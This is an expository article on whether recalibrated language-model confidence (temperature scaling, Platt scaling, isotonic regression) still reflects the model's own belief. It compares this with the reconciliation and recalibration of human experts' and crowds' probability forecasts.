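# Whether temperature-scaled or recalibrated language model probabilities still belong to the model

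## Credence, calibration and the standard corrections

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. When the next piece of text is the answer to a question, that probability looks like a measure of the model's confidence, and people use it to decide which answers to trust, which to pass to a human, and how much to stake on a forecast. These probabilities are often systematically too high or too low. For example, a model might answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, assign a probability of 0.95 to every answer, and get 800 of them right. An analyst who has seen this record writes down 0.80 the next time the model assigns 0.95 to an answer.

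The correction to 0.80 is hard to fault as forecasting, but it is much less clear whose probability 0.80 is. The model never output that number, and the analyst, who may know nothing about the question, got it from how other questions turned out. It is still natural to describe the model as "80% confident, after calibration", as though the correction had changed only the units in which the model's opinion was expressed.

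### From logits to probabilities

At each step a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or part of a word. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and a function named the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$. Exponentiation makes every term positive, and division by the total makes the terms sum to 1. Adding the same constant to all the logits changes nothing, so only the gaps between them matter. With two candidate answers, Yes and No, the formula reduces to

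$$p_{\text{yes}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})}}$$

The answer-logit difference in the exponent then equals the log-odds of Yes, ln(p/(1−p)). A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, and a difference of 2.944 gives 0.95.

Temperature is a positive number T that divides every logit before the softmax. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 spreads them apart. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that with K options, every probability approaches 1/K as T grows without limit, and the top option's probability approaches 1 as T approaches 0. At T = 1 the softmax gives the raw probability, though whether that setting has any special standing is disputed. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that dividing the logits by T is equivalent to raising each probability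 to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1, so an analyst who can see only the probabilities can still apply a temperature.

### Belief, track record and sorting

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident that some possibility holds has a credence of 0.8 in it. Philosophers often tie credences to bets. On the simplest version, someone with a credence of 0.95 in an answer should be willing to pay up to $95 for a ticket that pays $100 if the answer is right, and someone with a credence of 0.80 should pay up to $80. This version has problems, since a person who hates the anxiety of gambling may turn down good bets on things she firmly believes. Philosophers also disagree about whether the link to betting is part of what a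 credence is or only a norm for how a believer should act. On either view, a credence belongs to someone and concerns one proposition at a time, and nothing in the definition requires it to match a success rate.

Calibration is a property of a whole track record. Guo and colleagues explain it with 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8: if the forecaster is calibrated, 80 of them should be right. In symbols, with $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, $\hat{Y}$ for the answer and $Y$ for the truth,

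$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Mattei and Loureiro distinguish two uses of "calibration" for language models. A model's next-token probabilities can be calibrated, so that tokens given a probability of 0.3 appear about 30% of the time in ordinary text. Its confidence in its answers to questions can also be calibrated. A model with well-calibrated next-token probabilities may still have poorly calibrated answer confidence, and analysts mostly correct the latter.

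The usual yardstick is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, an analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose the model from the opening example also answers a second batch of 1,000 questions, assigns each answer a probability of 0.70, and gets 600 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 for the first batch and 0.10 for the second. The batches are the same size, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.125. ECE depends on the number of bins, and ten and fifteen are both common, so values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

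A forecaster can have an ECE of zero without being useful. The model is right on 70% of the 2,000 questions, so a forecaster that always reports 0.70 is perfectly calibrated on them. But it has no discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant forecaster scores 0.50, the same as chance. The overconfident model scores about 0.62, and replacing its 0.95s with 0.80s and its 0.70s with 0.60s would not change that score, because AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ordered.

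Real models can also be well calibrated but poor at discrimination. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven small models to answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence as a whole number out of 100. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of a set of school science questions correctly and had an ECE of only 0.068 before any correction. Its stated percentages were close to its actual accuracy on average, but its AUROC was 0.509, so they were almost no help in identifying which answers were wrong.

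A proper scoring rule measures the two qualities together. It assigns each probability forecast a penalty, and the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (Sicilia, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition in grading forecasts of how conversations will end. One such rule, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 or 0. Another, log loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is the average of −ln(probability given to what happened), and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Changing the forecast for the 1,000 answers from 0.95 to 0.80 cuts the Brier score from 0.183 to 0.160 and the log loss from 0.640 to 0.500.

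A lower Brier score need not mean better calibration, since it may come from better discrimination, according to scikit-learn's manual page *Probability calibration*. A forecaster can also discriminate better and still score worse. In the running example, only the model can tell harder questions from easier ones, yet over all 2,000 questions its raw Brier score is 0.216, worse than the 0.210 of the rival who always says 0.70. Correction improves the model's score to 0.200. But a calibrated forecaster does not always beat a miscalibrated one. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. One always says 50%. The other says 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is right each time, and on the remaining days says 49% when the true rate is 51%, or the other way round. The second forecaster is slightly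 miscalibrated but is still at least as good a guide for every decision.

### Temperature scaling

The correction in the opening example, from 0.95 to 0.80, divides the log-odds by the temperature T. A probability of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.944 and 0.80 has log-odds of 1.386, so T is 2.944/1.386, or about 2.12. This value of T also determines every other corrected probability. A raw 0.70 has log-odds of 0.847, which become 0.399 after the division, or a probability of about 0.60. A raw 0.99 becomes about 0.90, and a raw 0.50 stays at 0.50 for any T.

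With real data no one picks T from a single pair of numbers. The analyst runs the model on a calibration set, a batch of questions with known answers that played no part in training, and stores the logits. A search then finds the T that minimises the log loss on those questions:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\, \text{softmax}(z_i/T)_{y_i}$$

where $y_i$ is the correct answer to question $i$. That is the whole method: one fitted number, and the model's weights stay as they were. Shen fitted it on 200 questions per task (and minimised ECE directly, which is less usual). Mattei and Loureiro prove that the search is easy, because the loss is a convex function of 1/T and has a single lowest point as long as the model gets at least one calibration question wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the procedure ends up recommending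 certainty. With a small calibration set that is a real hazard, and one remedy they suggest is to forbid any T below 1.

Real cases look much like the invented one. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 82.4% of them. The ECE of its answer-token probabilities was 0.166, so if nearly all of the error was overconfidence, its average confidence was around 0.99. Applying a single fitted temperature of 1.82 reduced the ECE to 0.080, about half its original value.

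Fitting T minimises log loss, as training usually does, yet it still improves the probabilities. Guo and colleagues partly explain this with evidence from image classifiers. Late in training, one network's log loss on unseen images was getting worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so it was becoming both more accurate and more overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro count overfitting as one likely cause, but add that theoretical work on large models suggests a more complicated picture. Ma and colleagues add that, for language models, the training objective rewards predicting the next token rather than getting the finished answer right.

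Some general properties of temperature scaling bear directly on the question of whose number comes out.

- It never changes which answer is on top, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only correction linear in the logits with this property for every possible input.
- Raising T always raises the entropy of the probabilities over a fixed set of answers, entropy being a measure of how spread out they are.
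- Among all distributions with a given entropy, the temperature-scaled one is the closest to the original, if one measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another). In that sense the correction disturbs the model's output as little as it can for the amount of doubt it adds.

It is tempting to add that temperature scaling never changes which questions the model is more confident about. With two possible answers that is true, since the corrected probability is an increasing function of the raw one. With three or more it can fail. Let one question have raw probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another 0.58, 0.42 and 0. At T = 2 the top probability on the first question drops to 0.46 and on the second only to 0.54, so the two questions swap places. The order of the answers within each question survives, and the order across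 questions may not. (Corrections that give each question its own temperature disturb the order across questions more freely still.)

Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same multiplier on the log-odds to test a set of forecasts. Cox took a multiplier below 1, which corresponds to a T above 1, to mean that the "probabilities vary too much".

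### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A single temperature can move probabilities toward or away from 0.50, but not across it. If the answers at 0.95 had been right 30% of the time, correcting them would mean changing their log-odds from 2.944 to −0.847, and dividing by a positive T can't change the sign. Shen proves more generally that if a model's confidence is always above 0.50 and its accuracy is below 0.50, temperature scaling leaves an ECE greater than the difference between 0.50 and the accuracy. In eight of Shen's 22 pairings of model and task, the fitted temperature reached the top of its permitted range and the ECE ended up close to that lower bound.

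Platt scaling removes the restriction by adding a shift. It fits a slope a and an intercept b to some score s, usually the logit or the log-odds:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}}$$

This is logistic regression with one input and two fitted numbers, again using log loss. It needs only a modest amount of data, and Sicilia and colleagues used about 250 examples for a correction of this form. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling of a two-way choice is the special case where b = 0 and the slope is 1/T. The shift can make a large difference. Gemma3-1B, another of Shen's models, got 25.5% of the science questions right while stating very high confidence. Its ECE was 0.687 before correction, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling.

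Platt scaling's extra freedom loosens the tie between the corrected probability and what the model output. Ma and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether its own answer was correct and fitted Platt scaling to the probability it gave to the token "True". On a harder version of the mathematics problems, the fitted slope and intercept were 0.57 and −1.74. Applied to log-odds, those values turn a raw 0.95 into roughly 0.48, so an answer that the model had marked as almost surely true becomes slightly more likely false than true. The formula also allows a negative slope. The slope was positive in all of Shen's 22 pairings, but Ma and colleagues report a slope of −0.30 for Qwen3-4B on one easy problem set, which reverses the model's ordering. A negative slope probably reflects a calibration set with few errors, but the output is then hardly a correction of the model's confidence.

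Isotonic regression goes the other way: it insists on the ordering and gives up any fixed curve. It looks for the non-decreasing step function f that minimises squared error on the calibration set,

$$\min_f \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(y_i - f(p_i)\bigr)^2 \quad \text{with } f(p_i) \ge f(p_j) \text{ whenever } p_i \ge p_j$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The procedure is simple enough to do by hand. Put the answers in order of raw probability, compute the success rate at each level, and wherever a higher level has a lower success rate than the one before it, merge the two and give both their joint average. Suppose that there are 100 answers at each of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, with success rates of 60%, 55% and 80%. The first two levels are out of order, so both become 0.575, while 0.95 becomes 0.80.

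Isotonic regression fits one value per step, and the number of steps depends on the data, so it is flexible and easy to overfit. According to scikit-learn's manual, it does at least as well as Platt scaling given more than about 1,000 examples. Ma and colleagues often found large improvements with as few as 50, but sets on which the model rarely failed needed more, because a small sample of them contains few confident mistakes. Isotonic regression also merges confidence levels, so it often gives the same corrected probability to answers the model had ranked differently. Shen's models used about 20 distinct levels on average, which isotonic regression reduced to about 5, and in the worst cases to only one.

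### The other temperature

Temperature is best known as a setting that makes a language model's text more or less varied. Calibration uses the same arithmetic, dividing the logits by a constant, but for a different purpose. A user who raises the temperature to get livelier prose chooses the value by taste and changes which tokens the model emits. An analyst who fits a temperature for calibration chooses the value by comparison with known answers and applies it to probabilities the model has already produced. The two values can be unrelated. Shen generated every answer at a sampling temperature of zero, where a model always emits its top token, and then fitted calibration temperatures such as 0.97 for one model and task and 57.8 for another.

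The simple properties of temperature scaling also hold less well when the temperature is used to generate text. Software applies a sampling temperature to each token separately, which differs from applying it to whole texts. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token example in which lowering the temperature makes the output more varied over part of the temperature range, because it favours a first token that can be followed by either of two almost equally likely tokens.

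### What the correction works on

In practice, an analyst can choose from several numbers for "the raw probability", and they can differ. So far, this report has treated them as a single number.

Answer-token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence, since they come straight from the softmax, but the analyst still has to choose which tokens the softmax covers. In *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024) put about 10,000 yes-or-no questions to Llama 2 7B and computed its confidence with a softmax over the entire vocabulary and with a softmax over only the Yes and No tokens. Calibration error was lowest at a temperature of about 1.8 for the full vocabulary and about 33 for the two tokens. The model and the questions were the same, so a fitted temperature partly reflects how the analyst chose to read the logits.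 Ma and colleagues also observe that when a model reasons in writing before it answers, the answer tokens can be highly likely given the reasoning even when the reasoning is wrong.

An analyst can instead ask the same question many times and count how often the replies agree. If 19 of 20 do, the frequency is 0.95. This frequency averages over different lines of reasoning, so it may be well below the answer-token probability at the end of any one of them. It also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the text is, so that setting can affect the numbers that the calibration temperature later corrects.

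Finally, the analyst can ask the model for a percentage. This needs no access to logits, which many commercial systems do not expose. Unlike a Yes, however, the stated number has no logit of its own. Sicilia and colleagues therefore compute ln(p/(1−p)) from the stated figure and treat the result as if it were a hidden score, dividing it by a temperature and shifting it. A stated 100% has no finite log-odds, so the analyst must first lower it slightly. Models often state figures near 100%. In Shen's study, the median stated confidence lay between 80% and 100% for every model on every task, regardless of accuracy.

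The same corrections can be applied to all of these inputs. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) applies temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression to one model's token-based confidence and to its stated confidence, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) does the same for the stated confidence of smaller models. On one set of trivia questions in the second study, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.568 to 0.008. Even such a large improvement is weak evidence that the input was a belief, because an analyst could get well-calibrated probabilities by fitting the same kind of curve to the length of the answers, if length happened to track correctness.

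There are three main views of what the corrected number is. On the first, the model had a credence of about 0.80 all along and the correction uncovers it. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) comes close to this view, taking confidence to reflect "the model's underlying estimation of the data distribution". On the second, 0.80 is the output of a new forecaster, made up of the model and the correction together, and the model alone never held it. On the third, the model has only an ordering of answers from less to more confident, and 0.95 and 0.80 are two of the many numerical labels that would fit it.

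## Recalibrating human experts

Decision theorists faced the same puzzle with human forecasters in the 1970s. Suppose a meteorologist says the probability of rain is 2/3, but it rains on only half of the days when she says so. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, advise anyone who uses such forecasts to remember that "2/3 actually means 1/2". That is sound advice for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but it doesn't settle what the meteorologist believes. She may believe 1/2 and be bad at putting her beliefs into numbers, or she may believe 2/3, report it accurately, and overestimate the chance of rain.

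Dennis Lindley was a statistician, Amos Tversky a psychologist and Rex Brown a decision analyst. They wrote the report for the US Office of Naval Research, and a journal version followed in 1979. Their starting point is a comparison between the mind and a measuring instrument. A surveyor whose angles and distances do not fit together knows that some of the measurements are off, and uses plane geometry to adjust them. Someone whose probabilities do not fit together can use the laws of probability in the same way. The comparison has a weak spot, which the report admits. A surveyor can repeat a measurement and average out the errors, but a person who hears the same question twice is likely to remember the first answer. (Language models are easier subjects in this respect, since an analyst can put the same question to one many times from a fresh start.)

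### Beliefs, statements and an observer

The model has an event A, such as rain tomorrow, and two people, a forecaster and an investigator. The forecaster has a coherent probability π for A, meaning that π and her other probabilities together obey the laws of probability. She states a number q, which may differ from π because she has trouble articulating what she believes. The investigator hears q, never observes π, and is coherent by assumption.

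Every probability in the calculation belongs to the investigator, who needs three things:

- p(A), his own probability of rain before he hears the forecast.
- p(π | A), what he expects the forecaster to believe on days when it will rain, along with the same for days when it will not. This describes her skill.
- p(q | π), how he expects her statements to scatter around her beliefs. This describes her as a reporter of her own mind.

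The model also assumes that once π is fixed, q has no further connection with the weather, so errors in stating the number don't help predict it.

The internal approach uses these ingredients to estimate π:

$$p(\pi \mid q) \propto p(q \mid \pi)\, p(\pi)$$

The investigator takes the average of this distribution as his "reconciled" value. It is an estimate of what the forecaster believes, and she can play the investigator's part herself, for example when she looks back over her answers and notices that they conflict. The external approach skips her beliefs and goes straight to the weather:

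$$p(A \mid q) \propto p(q \mid A)\, p(A)$$

Here the forecaster has "no role except as the provider of data", and the result is the investigator's own probability of rain.

So the internal approach matches the view that a correction uncovers a credence, and the external approach matches the view that the corrected number comes from a new forecaster. The model leaves out the view that a forecaster has only an ordering, because it assumes she has a full set of coherent probabilities from the start. Lindley and colleagues hedge this assumption, writing only that she has them "in some sense".

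### One statement, two corrections

Their worked example uses log-odds throughout. The investigator thinks rain is as likely as not. If it is going to rain, he expects the forecaster's belief to average +1 in log-odds (a probability of 0.73). If it is going to stay dry, he expects −1 (0.27). In both cases her beliefs vary around the average with a standard deviation τ of 1. Her statements vary around her beliefs with a standard deviation σ of 0.5, so a forecaster who believes 0.50 could easily say anything from 0.27 to 0.73.

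Suppose she says 0.82, or 1.5 in log-odds. On the internal approach the investigator treats this as a noisy reading of π, so he averages it with what he would expect her to believe anyway. The weight on her statement is

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} = \frac{1}{1.25} = 0.8$$

The expected belief gets the remaining weight of 0.2. Given a statement this high, rain is about 91.7% likely, so the expected belief is 0.917 × 1 + 0.083 × (−1) = 0.834. The estimate of π is then 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.834 = 1.37, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80.

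The figure of 91.7% is the external answer. To get it, the investigator asks how much more often he would hear 1.5 on a wet day than on a dry one. Her statements have a variance of τ² + σ² = 1.25 around +1 or −1, and for two normal curves with the same variance the log of the ratio is a straight line in q:

$$\ln\frac{p(A \mid q)}{1 - p(A \mid q)} = \frac{1 - (-1)}{1.25}\, q = 1.6\,q$$

A statement of 1.5 becomes 2.4, or 0.92. The report also works through a milder forecast.

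| Stated probability | Internal: estimate of her belief | External: his probability of rain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Multiplying log-odds by 1.6 is the same as dividing them by 0.625, so the external rule is temperature scaling with T = 0.625. The investigator did not choose that form for convenience. It follows from his picture of the forecaster. If the averages are μ₁ for wet days and μ₂ for dry days, and rain need not be an even bet, the same calculation gives

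$$\ln\frac{p(A \mid q)}{1 - p(A \mid q)} = \ln\frac{p(A)}{1-p(A)} - \frac{\mu_1^2 - \mu_2^2}{2(\sigma^2+\tau^2)} + \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\, q$$

This is Platt scaling, a slope and an intercept applied to the log-odds. Someone who fits it to an expert's record gets the external answer for an expert of this kind, even if they had no such model in mind.

The two corrections move in opposite directions, and neither is a mistake. An extreme statement is more likely than a moderate one to contain a slip that pushed it outward, so the best guess about her belief is slightly less extreme than what she said. But this forecaster is also timid. Even if she never slipped, a belief of 1 in log-odds would justify the investigator in holding 2, because she rarely believes anything that high on a dry day. Lindley and colleagues give the extreme case of a meteorologist who says 0.6 before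 every wet day and 0.4 before every dry one. An investigator who hears 0.6 from her can be certain of rain. If she makes no slips, though, she does believe 0.6, and the internal approach does not change it.

### When the two corrections agree

The reconciled value is also the investigator's probability of rain if p(A | π) = π, that is, if he would simply adopt the forecaster's belief once he knew it. With normal curves this takes two conditions:

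$$\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\tau^2} = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2} = \ln\frac{p(A)}{1-p(A)}$$

In the worked example the first ratio is 2, so the condition fails. Lindley and colleagues say they know of no simple interpretation for this condition. In this report's terms, it means that the investigator must regard her beliefs as calibrated, even if her statements are not. Moving the averages in the example from ±1 to ±0.5 satisfies both conditions. A stated 0.82 then becomes 0.78 internally and 0.77 externally, and the small gap comes from averaging log-odds instead of probabilities.

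This condition matters a good deal for language models, because a track record cannot show whether it holds. Comparing statements with outcomes fixes μ₁, μ₂ and the total variance σ² + τ², but not how much of that variance comes from beliefs and how much from slips. For example, the language model whose 0.95s were right 80% of the time has a fitted temperature of 2.12, which multiplies log-odds by 0.47. If its raw probabilities serve as q and follow the normal pattern, one explanation is that its beliefs are calibrated and slips account for 53% of the variance in its outputs. The internal and external answers are then both 0.80. Another explanation is that there are no slips and the model believes the 0.95 it outputs, so the internal answer is 0.95 and the external answer is still 0.80. Both explanations predict the same right and wrong answers and the same temperature.

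To choose between them, an investigator needs more evidence about π, which Lindley and colleagues take from the forecaster's other statements. Suppose she gives 0.6 for an event and 0.3 for its opposite. If the second number is right, the first should have been 0.7. Averaging the two in log-odds gives 0.65, with half the variance of either statement alone. In another example, someone puts the chance of a US energy crisis within ten years at 0.70. He then gives 0.50 if new solar methods arrive, 0.80 if they do not, and a 0.50 chance that they will arrive, which together imply 0.65. The reconciled value, 0.67, is three times as precise as the original if his errors are independent, but only one and a half times as precise if they have a correlation of 0.5. Errors probably are correlated when one person makes all the judgments about a topic.

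The internal approach uses no outcome data, which is attractive but limits what it can show. It can show that 0.65 summarizes what she thinks better than 0.6 does, but not that 0.65 is a good forecast. With plausible settings, the external approach turns the same pair of statements into 0.77.

### Trouble with the investigator

Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that the most obvious objection to their model is that it assumes a coherent investigator. If people are incoherent, it is unclear why he would be an exception, and if the forecaster can act as the investigator herself, it is unclear why she was incoherent to begin with. But if the investigator is incoherent too, his judgments must be reconciled before he can reconcile hers, and so on without end. Lindley and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming coherence at some point. They argue that it is not unreasonable to imagine a fallible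 person who, in a more reflective mood and with paper and pencil, can find and repair her own inconsistencies.

That reply is partly fair, but it assumes there is one right repair. Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, a companion report from the same year, describe a US defence official who had to estimate how many Soviet soldiers were under arms in Eastern Europe. He could start from the number of military installations, from an extensive study made in March 1976 plus growth since then, or from a reliable figure for one sector of Poland divided by its share of the total. Each method used information he already had, but they gave quite different probability distributions and led to different defence decisions, so it is unclear which distribution was his belief. Brown and Lindley suggest making the smallest changes to the judgments that further reflection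 would shift least. This requires new judgments about how stable the old ones are, and those can be incoherent too. The reconciled number also looks more like something the official would come to believe after more thought than something he already believed.

The model is hard to apply because it needs p(π | A), the investigator's view of what an expert will believe when the event is going to happen and when it is not. Lindley and colleagues concede that no one had shown that ordinary people or experts could make such judgments for realistic problems. Simon French, a decision theorist at Manchester, also objected that what the investigator expects the expert to believe may depend on the investigator's own beliefs, especially if the two have tended to agree in the past. If both have studied the same satellite picture, an investigator who starts from his own probability and then updates on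 the expert's could count the picture twice. Lindley and colleagues answer that their model partly allows for this, and that the data the two people share might explain the rest.

French's point also shows how much the external number depends on who is doing the correcting. If the investigator in the worked example had thought rain only 20% likely before he heard the forecast, the forecaster's 0.82 would have taken him to 0.73, not 0.92, even though her statement and her skill were the same. *Calibration and the Expert Problem*, a later paper on how a decision maker should use an expert's probability, even suggests that calibration cannot usefully be defined independently of the decision maker. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) makes the related point that the common advice that one can safely act on a calibrated forecast as if it were correct holds for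 a person who knows nothing else about the case. A correction that an analyst fits to past results is a correction for that person, and anyone with further information should arrive at a different probability.

### Correcting intelligence analysts

Good data on real experts are scarce, partly because few organisations track the accuracy of their experts' forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied a unit whose analysts gave their predictions numerical probabilities from 0/10 to 10/10. They collected 1,514 forecasts from reports written between March 2005 and December 2011 and had subject experts track the outcomes. One typical forecast gave a probability of 1/10 that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

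The analysts forecast well, with 94% of their forecasts on the right side of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.940, but they were underconfident. Mandel and Barnes corrected for this by multiplying the log-odds by a constant. They tried values from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and 2.2 gave the best calibration. This is temperature scaling with T of about 0.45. It reduced the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes chose the constant and measured the improvement on the same forecasts, so the 4.2 figure is somewhat optimistic, though fitting one constant to 1,514 forecasts leaves little room for overfitting.

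The unit's scale had only nine values, so Mandel and Barnes also tried a version that rounds each corrected number to the nearest of them. This turns 0.75 into 0.9, 0.9 into 1 and 0.1 into 0, and it works almost as well, with a gap of 4.6 points. But changing a 1/10 chance of war to no chance is hard to defend as a report of the analyst's opinion, even if it may be close enough as a summary of how the unit's 1/10 forecasts had turned out, because the analyst could have chosen 0 and did not.

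Mandel and Barnes offer two explanations for the analysts' underconfidence. They write that it occurs when analysts "discriminate better than they think they can", which puts the error in the analysts' beliefs. But they also find signs of a professional norm against overstatement, which would put the error in what analysts report. For example, an analyst might be 90% sure and write 0.75 to be safe. Analysts were more underconfident on harder questions (a median of −0.106 on an index where zero is unbiased, against −0.044 on easier ones) and on questions that mattered more to policymakers (−0.071 against −0.044). In Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, Mandel and Barnes attribute the result for harder questions to the pressure on analysts to get things right.

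The effect of importance is more informative than the effect of difficulty. A question's importance to a minister has no obvious bearing on the strength of the evidence, and the effect persisted when Mandel and Barnes allowed for difficulty. This suggests that at least part of the timidity came from analysts writing more cautiously than they thought, and to that extent multiplying by 2.2 recovers something they believed. The evidence is not conclusive, because people may also become less sure of themselves when the stakes are high, and the multiplier is 2.2 under either explanation.

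"Recalibration" has a different meaning in some of this literature. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts a fictional case in which a detained man belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts learned each tribe's size, how common twelve features were in each tribe, and which of those features the man had, and then gave a probability for each tribe. The four probabilities should have summed to 1, but the average sum was 1.54 among analysts who worked as they liked and 1.77 among those who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a standard method in intelligence work.

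The researchers replaced each analyst's numbers with the closest set that sums to 1. For example, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 1.2, so each drops by 0.05. Lindley and colleagues had used the same arithmetic on a man whose probabilities for five causes of his own death added up to 0.83, raising each by 0.034. A stated 0.3 becomes 0.25 in the first example but would stay at 0.3 in a set that already summed to 1, so the correction is not an increasing function from raw to corrected probability. It needs no track record, yet it reduced the average error, measured against the answer from Bayes' theorem, from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09.

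The same experiment gives reasons to doubt that the improvement came from coherent beliefs the analysts had all along. When the analysts judged whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities summed to 0.98 in one group and 0.95 in the other, close to the 1 that coherence requires. The excess over 1 appeared when the question had four parts, and it went in one direction. Random slips around a fixed set of beliefs would not produce that pattern. Mandel and colleagues also ran the procedure on random numbers, and the error fell from 0.33 to 0.21. Much of the benefit came from forcing four numbers to sum to 1, which helps even when the numbers reflect no opinion.

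### People who adjust an adviser's numbers

In most of these cases the expert is absent when the correction happens. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, stress that the users of a forecast, or go-betweens such as decision analysts, apply the transformation without involving the judge. Their example is an investor who thinks his financial advisers are biased and adjusts their estimates before he trades. He is taking the external approach, because he wants a better number to act on and need not form an opinion about what the advisers privately believe. *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* similarly holds that people who use expert judgments as data should scrutinize them as they would any other data.

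Shlomi and Wallsten found in 2010 that judges notice when an adviser's probabilities are miscalibrated and can adjust them mentally. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* compared participants' use of an adviser's confidence with the best possible use of it. Participants discounted advisers whose confidence was high across the board, but much less than they should have, with a coefficient of −0.23 that differed from the optimal one by 0.35. As a result, they relied too heavily on overconfident advisers. They also gave too little weight to changes in an adviser's confidence from one trial to the next, which were highly predictive.

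Recalibration corrects how confident people's judgments are and mostly leaves their accuracy unchanged. In *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, volunteers judged whether images showed blast cells, and the researchers fitted a slope and an intercept on the log-odds for each person. Accuracy went from 68.7% to 68.2%, while the distribution of the judgments and their calibration changed much more. The correction added no information about the cells beyond what was already in the volunteers' raw answers.

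### Correcting a crowd

Averaging several people's probabilities usually gives a number that is too close to 0.5, so forecasters often move the average closer to 0 or 1, which is called extremizing. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the problem to distorted reports and missing information, two causes that correspond well to the internal and external approaches.

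The distortion arises because probabilities are bounded at 0 and 1. Suppose three people all believe 0.95, but one reports a probability that is too low by 2 in log-odds and another reports one that is too high by the same amount. They say 0.72, 0.95 and 0.99. The errors don't cancel because there is much more room below 0.95 than above it, so the average is 0.89. Extremizing the average back to 0.95 recovers the probability that all three believed. The median and the average of the log-odds would both have given 0.95 without any correction.

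Missing information can make a group's forecast too moderate even when each person reports the right probability given what they know. Suppose three people start from even odds, and each sees one independent piece of evidence that justifies 0.70. A person who had seen all the evidence would add the three log-odds of 0.847 and arrive at 0.93. Averaging the log-odds of the three reports or taking their median still gives 0.70, and extremizing that to 0.93 produces a probability that nobody in the group held. Baron and colleagues show that one family of curves can approximately remove both problems, with different settings for the mean and the median. They add that comparing the mean with the median can in principle help to tell the causes apart, because only missing information affects the median.

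This is one of the few proposed tests in this debate of whether a correction restores beliefs or adds to them. It requires a crowd, and it assumes that people's errors are random. If everyone in the crowd shades their answers toward 0.5 out of caution, the median is also too close to 0.5, and the pattern looks like the result of missing information.

Extremizing also has limits. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* confirms that averages of well-calibrated probabilities are underconfident, but argues that the natural point to move away from is the event's base rate, not 0.5. On several public data sets, its method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that whoever aggregates the forecasts is free to choose how strongly to extremize them. This should trouble an analyst who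 thinks of the result as "what the crowd really believes", since two analysts with different settings would report different beliefs for the same crowd. If an analyst instead presents the result as his own forecast, the setting is a modelling decision that he can test against later outcomes.

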